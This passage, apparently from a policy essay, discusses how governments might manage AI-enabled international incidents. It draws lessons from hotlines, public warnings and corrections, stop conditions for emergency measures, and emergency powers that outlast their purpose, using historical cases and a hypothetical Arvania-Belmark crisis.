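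Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but the presidents have moved in the same direction. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

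Bessent's wording leaves out the intrusions most likely to cause a misunderstanding. A spy service may not regard sending an agent into a command network as a major military operation, but discovering the agent could make the other side readier to strike first. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that Trump told reporters he and Xi had not discussed what minimal safeguards would mean, so Jiang's problem of definitions remains.

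Sisson's rule covers only the decision to start an attack, but an agent might stray into a nuclear system after a human has approved a different target. Governments would need to add limits on where an agent can go, and a duty to tell the other side when an agent exceeds them. The rule would also not apply to a private company's agents, which caused the incidents of 2026.

### Why some hotlines work and others go unanswered

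The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written text, which reduced translation errors and gave each side time to think. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

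Military officers can also use a hotline to stop fighting. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes between India and Pakistan, the two countries' directors of military operations spoke on theirs and agreed to cease fire. (The governments disagree about how much American mediation contributed.)

China has been harder to reach. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, and American diplomats struggled for hours to find anyone in Beijing who would discuss it. In 2008 the two militaries agreed to set up a telephone link. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. The Straits Times quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may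 take days if not longer".

Better equipment would not have changed this. In 1967 Moscow and Washington both wanted to stay out of the war, but in 2023 a Chinese official who answered the phone would have had to defend something his leaders had not yet explained. Chinese officials might also think that a hotline would encourage the United States to take more risks near China, because it would offer a way out if something went wrong.

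An AI incident channel could partly avoid the problem if duty officers on both sides had standing authority to confirm receipt, say that an investigation has begun and give a time for the next message. None of these replies would commit a leader to a position. The officers could also exchange routine reports of minor incidents, so that a message would not itself be a sign of crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly call for a habit of talking before an emergency. If Beijing leaves routine messages unanswered, Washington will at least know not to rely on the channel in a crisis.

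### Telling the public

A public warning should tell particular people what to do and for how long, as in "Do not drink tap water in these three districts before Thursday's test results." A vague warning such as "AI-enabled attackers are targeting our infrastructure" frightens many more people without telling them how to protect themselves, and may send healthy people to understaffed hospitals. Foreign governments may also take it as the start of an accusation.

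After 2001, the United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert that gave a general level of danger for the whole country but little guidance on how to respond. In nine years the level never fell below "elevated". The government replaced the system in 2011 with alerts that describe a threat, suggest what people can do and carry an expiry date.

Officials should write a correction before they issue a warning, in case the warning is wrong. On 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency knew of the error within minutes, but it had no prepared message to cancel the alert, and the correction took 38 minutes to reach phones.

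Once leaders have committed themselves to an early attribution, it is harder to correct. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. The UN Security Council named ETA in a resolution the same day. Evidence soon pointed to Islamist terrorists, but ministers kept emphasizing ETA as a suspect. Their party lost an election three days after the attack, partly because many voters thought it had misled them.

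Poland was more careful in November 2022, when a missile killed two people near its border with Ukraine. Some early press reports blamed Russia, and people were already asking whether NATO would have to respond. Poland's foreign ministry called the missile "Russian-made", which was accurate whether Russia or Ukraine had fired it, since both used such weapons. The next day Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray, and they had little to retract.

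After an AI-enabled incident, a government could say that the attackers used a certain tool without suggesting that the tool's country of origin was responsible, just as calling a weapon "Russian-made" does not mean that Russia used it. If a government has already made a false accusation, the person who made it should tell the accused government privately, then withdraw the accusation as prominently as they made it. The correction should also list the sanctions or restrictions that were based on the mistake and when they will end.

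### Ending the response

A government cannot end a crisis by demanding something that the other side is unable to do. Arvania first asked Belmark to stop its attacks, but criminals were responsible, so Belmark had nothing to stop. A good stop condition is one that an innocent government could also meet, such as handing over server records or helping with arrests. Each measure should also expire on a fixed date unless ministers vote to renew it. For Arvania, the list might look like this:

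| Measure | What would end it | Expires after | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals disconnected | The supplier closes the flaw and independent testers cannot get back in | 7 days | The testers' report |
| Border closure | Tests show that the infection does not spread easily between people | 14 days | Case records that doctors in both countries share |
| Troops and aircraft dispersed | Doctors clear the bases | 14 days | Belmark's satellite images |
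| Chip ban | Hosting companies in Belmark close the attackers' accounts | 30 days | The companies' records and Arvania's own network logs |

Once its bases are safe, Arvania should start by bringing its dispersed aircraft back, because their dispersal looks most like preparation for war and Belmark can see them return. It can then lift other measures in steps and watch whether Belmark does the same. If it waits for a complete settlement, every measure stays in place until the two sides resolve the hardest question, which may be who was responsible.

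The end of the Cuban missile crisis shows that governments can verify a settlement without full inspection. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles, but Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships, where American aircraft could photograph them. President John F. Kennedy lifted the naval blockade on 20 November, after the Soviet Union also agreed to withdraw its bombers. Software is harder to count than missiles, because a developer can delete one copy of a model and keep another. After an AI-enabled attack, governments may have to verify the other side's behaviour instead, for example by checking that the same accounts and methods do not reappear for some months.

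The last step is a review that can overturn the original judgement. The reviewers should be people who did not make the attribution, and they need access to the secret evidence as well as the public statement. They should ask what officials believed on each day, which measures helped, and whether the accused government should still be held responsible for the incident. A government that controls the review can also stop it. In January 2025 the US administration dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A law that fixes the reviewers' terms and a publication date would make a review harder to stop.

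### When emergency measures become permanent

Routine renewal is the most visible sign that an emergency power has become permanent. In April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which gave him the power to impose sanctions, and presidents renewed it every year for at least a decade. The threat is real and the sanctions may be useful, but a power that a country needs for ten years belongs in an ordinary law, which legislators can debate and limit. Ministers who renew an emergency measure should have to cite evidence from the period since the last renewal.

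Another sign is that the reason for a measure changes while the measure stays the same. In March 2020 American health officials used a public-health law to turn migrants away at the borders because of COVID-19. By April 2022 they had concluded that the policy was no longer necessary, but states that wanted to limit migration persuaded a court to keep it in place, and it lasted until May 2023. A chip ban could also outlast its original purpose if officials introduced it to stop an attack and later defended it as a way to stay ahead in AI.

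Budgets and staffing can show that an emergency measure is becoming permanent before any minister admits it. A temporary monitoring centre may sign a ten-year lease, or an agency may start using emergency access to AI developers' records for ordinary tax and fraud cases. Companies that profit from a restriction may begin to lobby for it. Officials can check by asking the people who run a measure what event would make them stop. If that event has already happened, ministers should end the measure or explain publicly why they are keeping it.
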